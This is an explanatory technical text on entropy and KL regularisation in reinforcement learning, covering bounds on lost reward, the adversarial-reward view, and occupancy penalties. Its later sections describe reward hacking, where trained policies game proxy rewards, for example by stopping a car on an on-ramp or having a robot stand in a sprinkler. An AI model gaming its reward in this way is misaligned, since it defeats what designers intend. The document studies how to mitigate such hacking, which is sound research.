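This is still well above the 0.40 under the KL penalty, because a state with only one action gets no bonus. The paper's example shows the same limitation. One action leads directly to the end and another leads to a state with n equivalent actions, with equal rewards on both routes. The ordinary entropy bonus gives the direct route a probability of 1/(n + 1), and the rescaled bonus gives it 1/3 for every n above 1. The rescaling removes the effect of the number of duplicates but still favours the route that offers a choice.

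When actions are continuous, the usual replacement for entropy depends on the units of the action. Mohammadpour and colleagues give the example of changing a robot's acceleration from metres per second squared to feet per minute squared. This multiplies every value by about 11,800, so it raises the entropy by log 11,800 ≈ 9.4 for each dimension of the action. The increase is the same at every state, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies if all runs have the same length. It does matter when the agent can affect how long a run lasts, or when an algorithm compares the entropy with a fixed target.

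Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous control, can adjust its coefficient to keep entropy above such a target, by default −1 per action dimension. If a one-dimensional action can only range from −0.005 to 0.005, the highest possible entropy is log 0.01 ≈ −4.6, so no policy can reach the target of −1 and the coefficient keeps growing. Mohammadpour and colleagues instead set the target a fixed fraction of the way from the lowest reasonable entropy to the highest, and recommend about 0.77.

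The clearest demonstration is a grid with n dimensions, where the agent moves from one corner to the opposite corner and loses 1 at every step until it arrives. With α = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, the time to reach the goal became very large for n above 6 under the ordinary bonus, but stayed close to the shortest path under the rescaled one. This threshold matches the point where the bonus for moving at random first exceeds the step penalty. With 2n actions, that bonus is 0.4 log(2n) per step, which is 0.99 for n = 6 and 1.06 for n = 7.

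On the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, rescaling with a fixed coefficient didn't reduce rewards and often raised them. These tasks don't test the argument about states with different numbers of actions, because the action space is the same throughout a task, so dividing by the range amounts to choosing a different coefficient for each task. *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* also reports tests with automatic adjustment of the coefficient. When actions ranged only from −0.1 to 0.1, the policy couldn't reach the standard target and learning failed. When they ranged from −4 to 4, the old and new targets performed similarly.

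The drug-design experiment tests the argument more directly. An agent builds a molecule from fragments, and the number of available actions depends on what it has already built. Under the ordinary bonus, the agent favoured states with many possible additions. The rescaled version had a higher median reward than both the ordinary version and GFlowNets, a method that trains a policy to sample molecules in proportion to their scores. It also found many distinct high-scoring molecules. The scores came from a model that predicts reactivity, so the experiment supports the rescaled bonus as a search method but doesn't show that the molecules would work as drugs.

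### How much reward the penalty costs

Let π° be a policy with the highest expected return and π* the best policy under an entropy bonus. Write R(π) for a policy's expected return and H_total(π) for its expected discounted sum of entropies. If no state has more than |A| actions, the entropy at each step is between 0 and log|A|. The discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so H_total is between 0 and log|A|/(1 − γ). Therefore

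R(π°) ≤ R(π°) + αH_total(π°)
≤ R(π*) + αH_total(π*)
≤ R(π*) + α log|A|/(1 − γ)

The first step holds because entropy is never negative, the second because π* maximises the regularised objective, and the third because of the upper limit on H_total. The loss in expected return is therefore at most α log|A|/(1 − γ). This is the general bound of Geist and colleagues applied to entropy.

In *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Müller and Cayci apply the same argument to a KL penalty. The loss is at most β times the total discounted divergence of π° from the reference, so it is small if the reference is close to an optimal policy.

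They then show that, for any fixed problem, the loss falls much faster than this bound once the coefficient β is small enough. Let Δ be the smallest gap in value, over all states, between the best action and a suboptimal one, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. As β shrinks, the loss falls roughly as exp(−Δ/β), up to a factor that is a power of 1/β. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so the exponent cannot be improved.

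The robot gets a return of 1 if it takes the main aisle at once and 0.9 if it takes a detour first, so Δ is 0.1. The table compares the robot's actual loss under the entropy bonus with the linear bound.

| α | Expected return lost | Bound α log 2/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.35 |
| 0.02 | 0.00068 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000045 | 0.069 |

Reducing α from 0.02 to 0.01 halves the bound but makes the actual loss about 150 times smaller.

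The proof treats 1/β as time. As β falls, the best regularised policy starts from the reference and follows the path that the natural policy gradient algorithm would take in continuous time with no penalty. Along this path, each action's probability grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. Near the optimum, every suboptimal action has an advantage of about −Δ or lower, so its probability decays exponentially.

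The linear bound is still needed alongside the exponential rate. In a one-step choice between two actions whose rewards differ by g, the loss under an entropy bonus with coefficient α is g/(1 + exp(g/α)). For any α, this loss is largest when g is about 1.28α, where it is about 0.28α, so the worst-case loss is proportional to α. The exponential rate applies only once α is small compared with Δ, and as Müller and Cayci note, one usually can't know Δ without solving the problem.

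How fast the loss shrinks also depends on the regulariser. With a penalty proportional to −Σ log π(a|s), which rises more steeply than negative entropy as a probability approaches zero, the loss shrinks only in proportion to the coefficient.

Müller and Cayci also show that choosing the coefficient to suit the number of training steps k improves their guarantee for natural policy gradient with an entropy term, from an error of order (log k)/k to one that falls exponentially in √k. But without the entropy term, the same algorithm's error falls exponentially in k. Regularisation therefore gives no asymptotic advantage in speed in this setting, which assumes exact gradients and a separate probability for every state and action. The result doesn't cover an agent that has to explore and learn from samples.

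### Which optimal policy remains as the coefficient vanishes

Several policies can share the highest expected return. In a single choice with tied rewards, a vanishing entropy bonus divides probability evenly between the best actions, but this is no longer true when other choices follow. If Left and Right in our example both lead to a reward of 1, one run goes through Left and four go through Right. The agent therefore goes Right with probability 0.8 at every positive α, and also in the limit as α approaches zero.

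A KL penalty towards the uniform policy can produce the opposite preference. Suppose that only one of the four actions after Right gives a reward of 1, while the others give 0. Left and Right are still equally good without a penalty. But after Right, the agent has to depart from the uniform policy to take the good action reliably, which incurs a penalty of about β log 4. This penalty shrinks to 0 as β does, but the agent becomes more sensitive to small differences in value at the same rate. The odds of Right against Left therefore approach exp(−log 4) = 1/4, and the probability of Right approaches 0.2.

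In general, the limit is the optimal policy with the smallest total divergence from the reference, where each state's divergence is weighted by how often the policy visits that state. Müller and Cayci prove this for finite problems, as do Jhaveri and colleagues. In this example, going Right with probability 0.2 gives a total divergence of 0.470, compared with 0.693 for an even split.

In a later theorem, Müller and Cayci describe the limiting policy under a uniform reference as splitting evenly between the optimal actions at every state. The example shows that this isn't true in general, although the exponent of their convergence rate still holds. Jhaveri and colleagues found the same discrepancy in a three-state problem, where the learned policy collapsed onto one of two equally good actions in one state as they lowered the coefficient.

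It can matter which optimal policy remains, because policies with the same average return can carry different risks. In another example, one optimal action always gives a return of 2, while another gives 4 or 0 with equal probability.

Jhaveri and colleagues reach the even split by computing the Q-values with a small coefficient σ and turning them into action probabilities with a larger coefficient β. They shrink σ faster than β, for example by setting σ = β². In the last Left/Right example, the difference in value is then about β² log 4. Dividing it by β leaves β log 4, which goes to zero as β shrinks. The probability of Right is 0.465 at β = 0.1 and approaches 0.5. At any positive β, this policy isn't optimal under the regularised objective. In the limit, it keeps the reference's proportions among the optimal actions and gives all other actions zero probability.

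Their theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, so a user can't work out from it how small the coefficients need to be. With continuous actions, shrinking the coefficient may not raise the expected reward at all. If the reference is uniform between 0 and 1 and only the action exactly equal to 1/2 earns a reward, the reference picks that action with probability zero. Any policy with a finite KL penalty must do the same, so its expected reward is zero however small the coefficient is, although the best attainable reward is 1.

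## The penalty as a worst case over rewards

With a per-state penalty, a policy's regularised value equals its lowest expected return over a set of reward tables, although no single table ranks policies the same way. If the true reward is any table in the set, the policy's expected return is therefore at least its regularised value. Several papers use this guarantee to explain why regularised policies often keep working when the reward or the environment changes.

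### Writing the penalty as a minimum

Let q be any probability distribution over the actions at a state. Then

Σ π(a) log(q(a)/π_ref(a)) = KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π‖q)

KL(π‖q) is zero when q = π and positive otherwise, so the left-hand side is largest at q = π, where it equals KL(π‖π_ref). Multiplying by −β turns this maximum into a minimum:

−β KL(π‖π_ref) = min over q of E_π[−β log(q(a)/π_ref(a))]

where E_π averages over the actions that π draws. For a single choice, adding the expected reward gives

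J(π) = min over q of E_π[r_q(a)], where r_q(a) = r(a) − β log(q(a)/π_ref(a))

Each r_q is an ordinary reward table that we could write down before choosing a policy. The reward depends on the policy only once we take the minimum, because different policies have different worst tables. We can imagine an adversary who sees the policy's probabilities and must pick the table before the policy draws an action.

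If we plot expected reward against π(A) for a choice between two actions, each reward table gives a straight line. The regularised value is the curve formed by the lower edge of all these lines. Freezing the penalty at the probabilities of one policy q keeps only the line that touches the curve at q. This line gives the correct score for q but overestimates the score of any other policy π by β KL(π‖q).

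The table shows the adversary's choices in the earlier KL example, where A's reward is 1, B's is 0, the reference takes A with probability 0.1, and β = 0.5.

| Policy | A's reward in the worst table | B's reward in the worst table | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, π(A) = 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Best policy, π(A) = 0.451 | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.247 |
| Even mixture, π(A) = 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.294 | 0.245 |
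| π(A) = 0.9 | −0.099 | 1.099 | 0.021 |

The reference policy has no penalty, so its worst-case reward table is the original one. As a policy takes action A more often, A's reward in that policy's worst-case table falls and B's rises.

For the best policy, the adversary lowers A's reward by 0.753 and raises B's by 0.247, which makes the two actions equally good. Game theorists call this indifference, and it is the same equality that characterised the best policy earlier. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) uses it to check whether a learned policy is optimal, because a suboptimal policy, such as the even mixture, leaves the two actions unequal.

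### Which rewards the guarantee covers

The guarantee also holds for any reward r' that is at least as high as some r_q for every action. This means q(a) must be at least π_ref(a) exp((r(a) − r'(a))/β). Since q's probabilities sum to 1, a suitable q exists exactly when

Σ π_ref(a) exp((r(a) − r'(a))/β) ≤ 1

Brekelmans and colleagues derive this condition. The original reward satisfies it, with a sum of exactly 1.

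If A's reward falls from 1 to 0.5, A's term in the sum rises from 0.1 to 0.272. B's term then has to fall from 0.9 to 0.728, which requires B's reward to rise by at least 0.106. If B's reward stays at 0, any cut to A's reward breaks the condition. A's reward can't go below −0.151, the regularised value of always taking A, however much B's reward rises.

The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the simplest kind of mistake, where the designer overestimates one action's reward and gets the other right. The best policy may still do reasonably well after such a mistake. If the true reward is 0.5 for A and 0 for B, it earns 0.225, just below its regularised value of 0.247. If A's true reward is 0.6 instead, it earns 0.271, which is above that value. The set contains only the rewards for which the guarantee holds for every policy, so a particular policy can also meet its own guarantee on some rewards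 outside the set.

A guaranteed minimum also doesn't mean that the regularised policy beats the unregularised one. Mixing in some B helps only if B is really the better action. Suppose the true rewards are on the edge of the set. If they are 0.5 for A and 0.106 for B, the regularised policy earns 0.284, but always taking A earns 0.5. If they are 0 for A and 0.619 for B, the regularised policy earns 0.340 and always taking A earns nothing.

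A larger coefficient enlarges the set but lowers the guaranteed value. At β = 1, cutting A's reward to 0.5 requires raising B's by only 0.075, but the best policy's guarantee falls from 0.247 to 0.159. As β grows without limit, the best policy approaches the reference, and the set approaches all the rewards on which the reference earns at least its original 0.1, so the guarantee only restates the condition that defines the set.

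### The entropy bonus and its missing constant

For the entropy bonus, the same argument gives

αH(π) = min over q of E_π[−α log q(a)]

and the condition on r' becomes Σ exp((r(a) − r'(a))/α) ≤ 1. Because q(a) is at most 1, −α log q(a) is never negative. The adversary can therefore only raise rewards. At α = 0.5, the worst table for the best policy gives 1.063 to both actions, although the original rewards are 1 and 0. The original reward itself isn't in the set, since with two actions it gives a sum of 2.

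Eysenbach and Levine (2021) accept this consequence in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, where they state that the method is not robust to the reward it trains on. Brekelmans and colleagues avoid it by analysing the KL penalty towards the uniform policy instead. This change lowers every policy's score by the same constant, so the best policy's guaranteed value falls from 1.063 to 0.717, and the set of rewards now includes the original one.

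This constant also explains a disagreement about the coefficient α. The set grows with α when the constant is subtracted, but shrinks when it is left in, because a larger bonus also raises the value that the policy has to reach. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, an appendix by Eysenbach and Levine argues from this shrinking that a stronger entropy bonus may make policies less robust.

Other convex regularisers also define a set of rewards the adversary can choose from. A reward r' belongs to the set if Ω*(r − r') ≤ 0, where Ω* is the smoothed maximum from the one-step problem. This works because adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the smoothed maximum. Brekelmans and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 and a squared-norm penalty, shifted so that the uniform policy has no penalty. The best policy always takes the better action, and its worst-case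 rewards are 1.05 and 0.95. The adversary still lowers the better reward and raises the other, but the two stay unequal because the policy gives the worse action no probability.

### Longer problems

When a run has several steps, the condition on r' has to hold at every state separately. A large rise in reward at one state can't make up for a cut at another.

For the warehouse robot with the 50/50 reference and β = 0.1, the best policy takes the main aisle with probability 0.807 and has a regularised value of 0.952. The worst-case reward table for this policy gives 0.952 for the main aisle and 0.095 for the side aisle. The side aisle also leads back to the fork, which is worth 0.9 × 0.952 after discounting, so both aisles are worth 0.952 in total. The adversary only has to equalise the actions' total discounted values, not their immediate rewards.

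In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove a more general result for any objective that is a concave function of the occupancy measure. Their adversary can choose any reward but is penalised for moving away from the original. They also prove that the best regularised policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the worst-case reward, which they call striking. For the penalty used in soft actor-critic, however, this doesn't single out the regularised policy, because their proof shows that every policy has the same return on that reward. The robot's return is 0.952 however it divides its trips between the aisles.

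Brekelmans and colleagues plot the worst-case rewards in a grid where an agent earns 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. When the agent is next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. Under weak regularisation, the changes are small and the policy is almost deterministic. The plots illustrate the theory but don't test how common such reward errors are in practice.

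### Starting from the uncertainty

A designer might instead know which errors are likely and want the matching penalty. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, work in this direction. If the errors in the rewards at state s can be any δ in a set R_s, the worst case lowers a policy's value there by

Ω_s(π(·|s)) = max over δ in R_s of −Σ π(a|s) δ(a)

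which is a per-state penalty.

Suppose, for example, that the squared errors in the rewards for the actions at a state add up to at most ε². The worst errors are then proportional to −π, and the penalty is ε‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the square root of Σ π(a)². At ε = 0.5, the allowed errors include cutting A's reward alone from 1 to 0.5. The best policy always takes A, with a guaranteed value of 0.5. Mixing raises the guaranteed value only when ε exceeds 1, the difference between the two rewards. Protecting against independent errors therefore requires a different penalty from KL, and often requires no mixing.

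Derman and colleagues also associate the KL penalty with a smaller set of rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues describe this set as a box with the worst-case table at its corner. For the best policy in our example, the box contains only the tables that give each action a reward of at least 0.247, so it excludes the original reward.

*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that problems that maximise over policies and minimise over rewards often take a lot of computation to solve. Using the equivalent penalty reduces this computation because the learner doesn't need to search for the worst reward at each update. Derman and colleagues prove that policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm, converges at the same rate as it does without uncertainty.

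This equivalence relies on rectangular uncertainty, where the possible errors at one state don't depend on the errors at another. But a flawed reward is often wrong in the same way at many states. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) studies proxy rewards that are correlated with the true one and says that the existing analysis of regularisation doesn't cover this kind of uncertainty. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that policy entropy protects against an adversary with local information, while the entropy of the visited states protects against one with global information.

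### Uncertain transitions need another term

An error in the transition probabilities matters only if the possible next states have different values. A penalty on π(·|s) alone can't account for this, because it doesn't include those values. Derman and colleagues show that uncertainty about transitions adds a term that depends on the value function. If the errors in both the rewards and the transitions lie within Euclidean balls, of radius ε_R and ε_P, the total penalty at a state is

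(ε_R + γ ε_P‖v‖) ‖π(·|s)‖

where ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared state values. They call problems with both terms twice regularised. The penalty at one state now depends on how the policy acts elsewhere, so it is no longer a per-state penalty in the usual sense.

The formula can also be too conservative, because a full ball includes errors that would make the transition probabilities add up to more or less than 1. For example, if every state has the same value, no valid change in the transition probabilities affects the return, but the penalty for transition errors is still positive.

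*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* proves that no entropy bonus solves a problem with uncertain transitions, whether the bonus applies to actions, states or both. Eysenbach and Levine do prove a result about transitions for an ordinary entropy bonus, but it gives only a lower bound, and it requires a different reward. For a task with T steps and positive rewards r, the agent has to train on

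(1/T) log r + the entropy of the next state

The logarithm makes low rewards count more heavily. The entropy term favours states where the outcome is already random, because these are harder for an adversary to exploit. Computing this term requires knowing the transitions, unless they are equally random everywhere, in which case the term is constant and can be dropped. The regularised value on the new reward gives a lower bound on the original return under a set of changed transitions.

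With discrete actions, this set's budget for changes is at least the policy's total entropy over the run, so a larger coefficient allows larger changes. But small changes can use up a lot of the budget. In Eysenbach and Levine's one-dimensional example, the adversary increases the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to √2 and shifts the next state by b. The set includes this change only if the budget is at least b²/2 + 5.65, so a budget below 5.65 rules out the extra noise even without a shift.

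### Tests with changed rewards and environments

Eysenbach and Levine tested reward robustness on four simulated control tasks by evaluating each policy on its own worst-case reward, r − log π. Only the entropy-regularised method did well. But the average of −log π under a policy is its entropy, so the expected worst-case reward is the regularised objective itself. The test therefore confirms that the algorithm optimised its objective better than algorithms with a different objective did, but not that the policy would cope with the errors a designer is likely to make in the reward.

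Husain and colleagues also tested more ordinary errors in the reward. They trained soft actor-critic on a pendulum task after adding about 5 to every reward of −5 or less, then measured its performance on the true reward. Performance was better with some entropy regularisation than with none, but worse with a coefficient of 1. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they added about 3 to every reward of 0 or less. Some regularisation again helped, but performance fell at a coefficient of 2.5.

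These results support moderate regularisation, but the theory doesn't explain them. With a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, the guarantee covers a cut in one action's reward only if another action's reward rises at the same state. In these tests, the true reward is never higher than the training reward and is much lower in bad states, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The tests with changed environments give stronger evidence of practical benefit. In a task where a robot pushes a puck to a goal, Eysenbach and Levine added an obstacle after training. The policy trained without an entropy bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The entropy-regularised policy had learned several routes, some of which still worked. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst hole position. Both methods succeeded almost every time when the hole moved only slightly.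 When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the entropy-regularised policy still succeeded, and beyond that neither did.

These comparisons used soft actor-critic and TD3, which differ in more than the entropy bonus. In a test that isolates the bonus better, Eysenbach and Levine trained policies with several entropy coefficients and moved the puck after 20 steps. All the policies did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest coefficient could handle large disturbances. When they changed the masses of objects instead, a policy with a large coefficient did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness. Small coefficients gave little protection, so a bonus added only to help exploration may not make the final policy robust.

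The theorem doesn't cover the obstacle test either. Eysenbach and Levine's measure of change becomes infinite if a transition that was possible in training becomes impossible, and a solid obstacle blocks such transitions. A simpler explanation is that the policy had learned more than one way to reach the goal. Adding random noise to a policy doesn't have the same effect. In a navigation task, noise helped the unregularised policy get around a new obstacle but also sent the agent into low-reward areas. The entropy-regularised policy acted almost deterministically near those areas and varied its route only where there was room.

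An entropy bonus still favours poor options when there are many of them, as in the choice between A and 99 worthless actions. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiralerspong, Derman et al., 2025) studies the design of molecules and proteins, where an agent builds an object piece by piece and a proxy reward scores the result. The paper interprets regularisation as protection against errors in that score. But a finished protein sequence with room for up to three more amino acids, out of 20 kinds, can be extended in 8,420 ways. Even if every extension lowers the score by 5, an agent with an entropy coefficient of 1 stops at the finished sequence less than 2% of the time.

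A KL penalty towards the uniform policy can instead undervalue a good object that is several steps away, as it undervalued Right when only one of the four actions there was good. Jiralerspong and colleagues combine an entropy bonus with a KL penalty whose reference policy favours actions with high estimated values. They report that their method found better and more varied candidates than the methods they compared it with, on synthetic and real design tasks. Their formal goal is a high average proxy score among sufficiently different candidates, so reaching it wouldn't by itself show that the method protects against errors in the proxy.

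## Penalising where a policy goes instead of how it acts

A per-state penalty depends on how a policy acts at the states it visits. A designer who doesn't trust the reward in some part of the environment may care more about how much time the policy spends there.

Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps and starts at a fork. The reference policy enters a certain region with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays out of it for the whole run. A new policy always enters, and then acts as the reference policy would. Its KL penalty is log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 at the fork and zero at every later step, an average of 0.0046 per step. But it spends 999 of its 1,000 steps in a region that the reference policy avoids in 99% of runs.

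We can instead penalise the difference between the two occupancy measures. Dividing a policy's occupancy measure by its total gives μ(s, a), the fraction of time the policy spends taking action a in state s. In the example, this fraction is 100 times as large as under the reference policy for every state-action pair the new policy visits, so KL(μ‖μ_ref) is also log 100. It splits into two parts:

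KL(μ‖μ_ref) = KL(d‖d_ref) + Σ d(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π_ref(·|s))

where d(s) is now the fraction of time spent in state s. The sum on the right is the average per-state penalty, 0.0046. Nearly all of the 4.6 comes from the difference in the states visited.

### Totals, averages and detours

The action penalty is 4.6 if we add it up over the run and 0.0046 if we average it. The regularised objective uses the total, which for KL is never smaller than the divergence between the occupancy measures:

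KL(μ‖μ_ref) ≤ E[Σ γ^t KL(π(·|s_t)‖π_ref(·|s_t))]

The same bound holds without discounting for a run of fixed length. The right-hand side is then the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole runs, because the transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel. Keeping only the state and action at one step discards information, as does averaging over steps, so neither can increase the KL divergence.

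The fork alone therefore doesn't justify an occupancy penalty, since a larger coefficient on the action penalty would have the same effect. The two penalties have different effects when a policy acts unusually but ends up in the usual places. Suppose the fork leads instead to a side passage that rejoins the usual route after one step. A policy that always takes the passage still has a total action penalty of 4.6. But its occupancy measure differs from the reference only at the fork and in the passage, so the divergence is 4.6 × 2/1,000, or 0.0092.

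This affects the choice of coefficient. If always entering the region earns 9.9 more in total than the reference policy does, the action penalty ranks the reference policy first only when β is above 2.15. At that β, it also subtracts 9.9 for the side passage. An occupancy penalty scaled to subtract 9.9 for the region would subtract only 0.02 for the passage.

The size of the penalty also depends on the choice of divergence. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average of μ(s, a)/μ_ref(s, a) under the new policy, minus 1, which is 99 for the original fork. If the reference policy entered only once in 10,000 runs, the KL divergence would double to 9.2, while the χ² divergence would rise to 9,999.

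χ² also does not add up along a run as KL does. Suppose entering the region takes two choices in a row, each with a reference probability of 0.1. The KL penalties for the two choices still add up to 4.6. The χ² penalties add up to 9 + 9 = 18, but the χ² divergence between the occupancy measures is still about 99.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses an occupancy penalty to counter reward hacking, in which a policy does well on the proxy reward used in training but badly on the true reward. An earlier version was titled *Preventing reward hacking with occupancy measure regularization*.

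A correlated proxy is a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Requiring a correlation excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. A mediocre result doesn't count as hacking if the policy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy.

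In their traffic simulation, the true reward is a short average commute and the proxy is average speed. The two go together in ordinary human driving. But a policy trained on speed stops a car on the on-ramp, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind the stopped car wait forever.

Let Δ_true and Δ_proxy be a policy's improvements over the reference policy in average reward per step, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

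Δ_true ≥ (1/r) (Δ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²(μ‖μ_ref)))

To see why, we can rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The rescaled proxy minus r times the rescaled true reward then has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from μ_ref to μ changes the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Applying this bound to the difference and rearranging gives the theorem.

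The theorem suggests subtracting λ√χ² from the average proxy reward, where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. In the fork example, a policy that always enters the region has a χ² of 99, so √χ² is about 9.95. If r is 0.9, this policy is guaranteed to be an improvement only if it raises the average proxy reward by more than 4.3 standard deviations.

A designer can't calculate r without the true reward, so in practice they have to guess the coefficient. The guarantee also doesn't cover any policy that visits a state-action pair the reference policy never visits, because χ² is then infinite. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves on the reference under both rewards, but the bound is never positive. Maximising the bound in that problem would prevent hacking without guaranteeing any improvement.

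### Small changes that accumulate

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that average action penalties offer no such guarantee. Their theorem covers any penalty that is an increasing function of an f-divergence, such as KL or χ², averaged over the run. For each such penalty and each r, they construct an environment where some policy improves the penalised proxy objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy.

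For example, with γ = 0.99 and r = 0.5, about a quarter of runs in their construction start in a good state, from which one action leads permanently to a bad state. The reference policy takes this action with probability 0.01 at each step, and a new policy takes it with probability 0.02. The proxy swaps the rewards of these two states. The remaining runs stay in states where the proxy is correct and the policy has no influence.

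The new policy gains 0.083 standard deviations of proxy reward and loses the same amount of true reward. Its average action KL is only 0.0003, so a KL penalty with an ordinary coefficient hardly affects the result. The occupancy penalty from the theorem is 0.145, which more than cancels the gain.

The theorem applies when the penalty is fixed before the environment and its discount factor are chosen, so a coefficient suited to a particular environment might still prevent hacking there. In this example, an action KL penalty with a coefficient above about 254 would rule out the new policy, though a coefficient that large might also prevent useful changes elsewhere.

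### Results in simulated tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in the traffic simulation and three other control tasks. In the pandemic task, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their adverse political consequences. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the hacking policy keeps strict lockdowns even when infection rates are low. In the glucose task, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

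The reference policies for the three larger tasks imitate a model of human driving, a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown strategies, and a standard insulin controller. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
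| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The clearest difference is in the glucose task, where the action penalties did slightly worse than the reference policy. A policy that gives a little less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Most of the improvement there came from penalising occupancy rather than from using χ², since a KL penalty on state-action occupancy already reached −48.9. χ² mattered more in the gridworld, where KL penalties on occupancy reached at most 7.62.

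Laidlaw and colleagues tried a wide range of coefficients for each penalty, so a difference in normalisation probably doesn't explain these gaps. But they chose the best coefficient using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have access to.

The advantage was small in the traffic task. The action KL penalty beat the reference policy at every coefficient tested from 0.00025 to 0.01, and the χ² penalty on state occupancy did worse than either action penalty. In the pandemic task, the occupancy penalties improved on the reference policy but still did far worse than a policy trained on the true reward.

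In language-model fine-tuning, the two kinds of penalty coincide. If a whole response counts as one action, the prompt is the only state and the policy can't influence it, so the two divergences are equal. If each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, the state is the text so far. Only one sequence of tokens can produce each state, so the total discounted action KL equals the occupancy KL.

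Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ once models learn to hold long conversations or use tools. But the KL penalties are equal whenever each state records the entire history, so they would still be equal for an agent whose state is the full transcript, even if the replies it receives are random. They could differ with χ², or if the penalty compared only the condition of the outside world, such as the files on a computer.

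### Can the penalty separate hacks from improvements?

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a similar objective in four gridworlds, including tomato watering. It compares a safe reference policy, a policy that hacks the observed reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. The coefficient λ is useful only if the objective ranks the policy trained on the true reward above the other two.

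Let G be a policy's gain in observed reward over the safe policy, and D its divergence from it. If the hacking policy has the larger divergence, λ must satisfy

(G_hack − G_true)/(D_hack − D_true) < λ < G_true/D_true

The policy trained on the true reward ranks below the hacking policy when λ is below this range, and below the safe policy when λ is above it. If hacking earns more observed reward without moving further from the safe policy, no λ works. With both KL and √χ², the tests often found no suitable λ.

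They compare only three fixed policies, so training with the penalty might still find a policy that improves on the safe one. But the result is evidence against assuming that hacks are always further from the reference policy than real improvements are. Other researchers have used Laidlaw and colleagues' control tasks to test different remedies. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains against a worst-case reward, while *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* corrects the proxy using simulated human preferences.

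### Why the Bellman recursion fails

The soft Bellman equation requires a penalty per visit that depends only on the action distribution at that state. With an occupancy KL penalty, the penalty per visit also depends on how often the policy visits the state. In the fork example, the logarithm of μ/μ_ref inside the region is 4.6 if the policy always enters but 3.9 if it enters half the time. The value of entering therefore depends on the probability of entering, and the ordinary recursion no longer works.

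Neu and colleagues compare the two cases using entropy. The joint entropy of states and actions is the entropy of the states plus the conditional entropy of the actions given the state, which is the average per-state entropy. Write A(s, a) for the advantage of an action, calculated from the optimal values of the penalised problem. The conditional version of the KL penalty gives the same exponential policy as before, with probabilities that sum to 1 at each state separately. With the joint version, it is the optimal occupancy measure that has the exponential form:

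μ*(s, a) ∝ μ_ref(s, a) exp(A(s, a)/β)

One constant now normalises the whole environment. A solver has to find the values by minimising one function that combines all states and actions. The problem is still convex, so this is feasible when the environment is small and known.

In larger problems, μ/μ_ref is hard to estimate. A program can calculate an action penalty directly from the two policies' action probabilities, but it can only sample the states they visit. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the two policies' state-action pairs. With ideal training, its output is log(μ/μ_ref). For the χ² penalty, they subtract a multiple of the exponential of this output from the proxy reward and update the policy. They then retrain the discriminator, because μ has changed.

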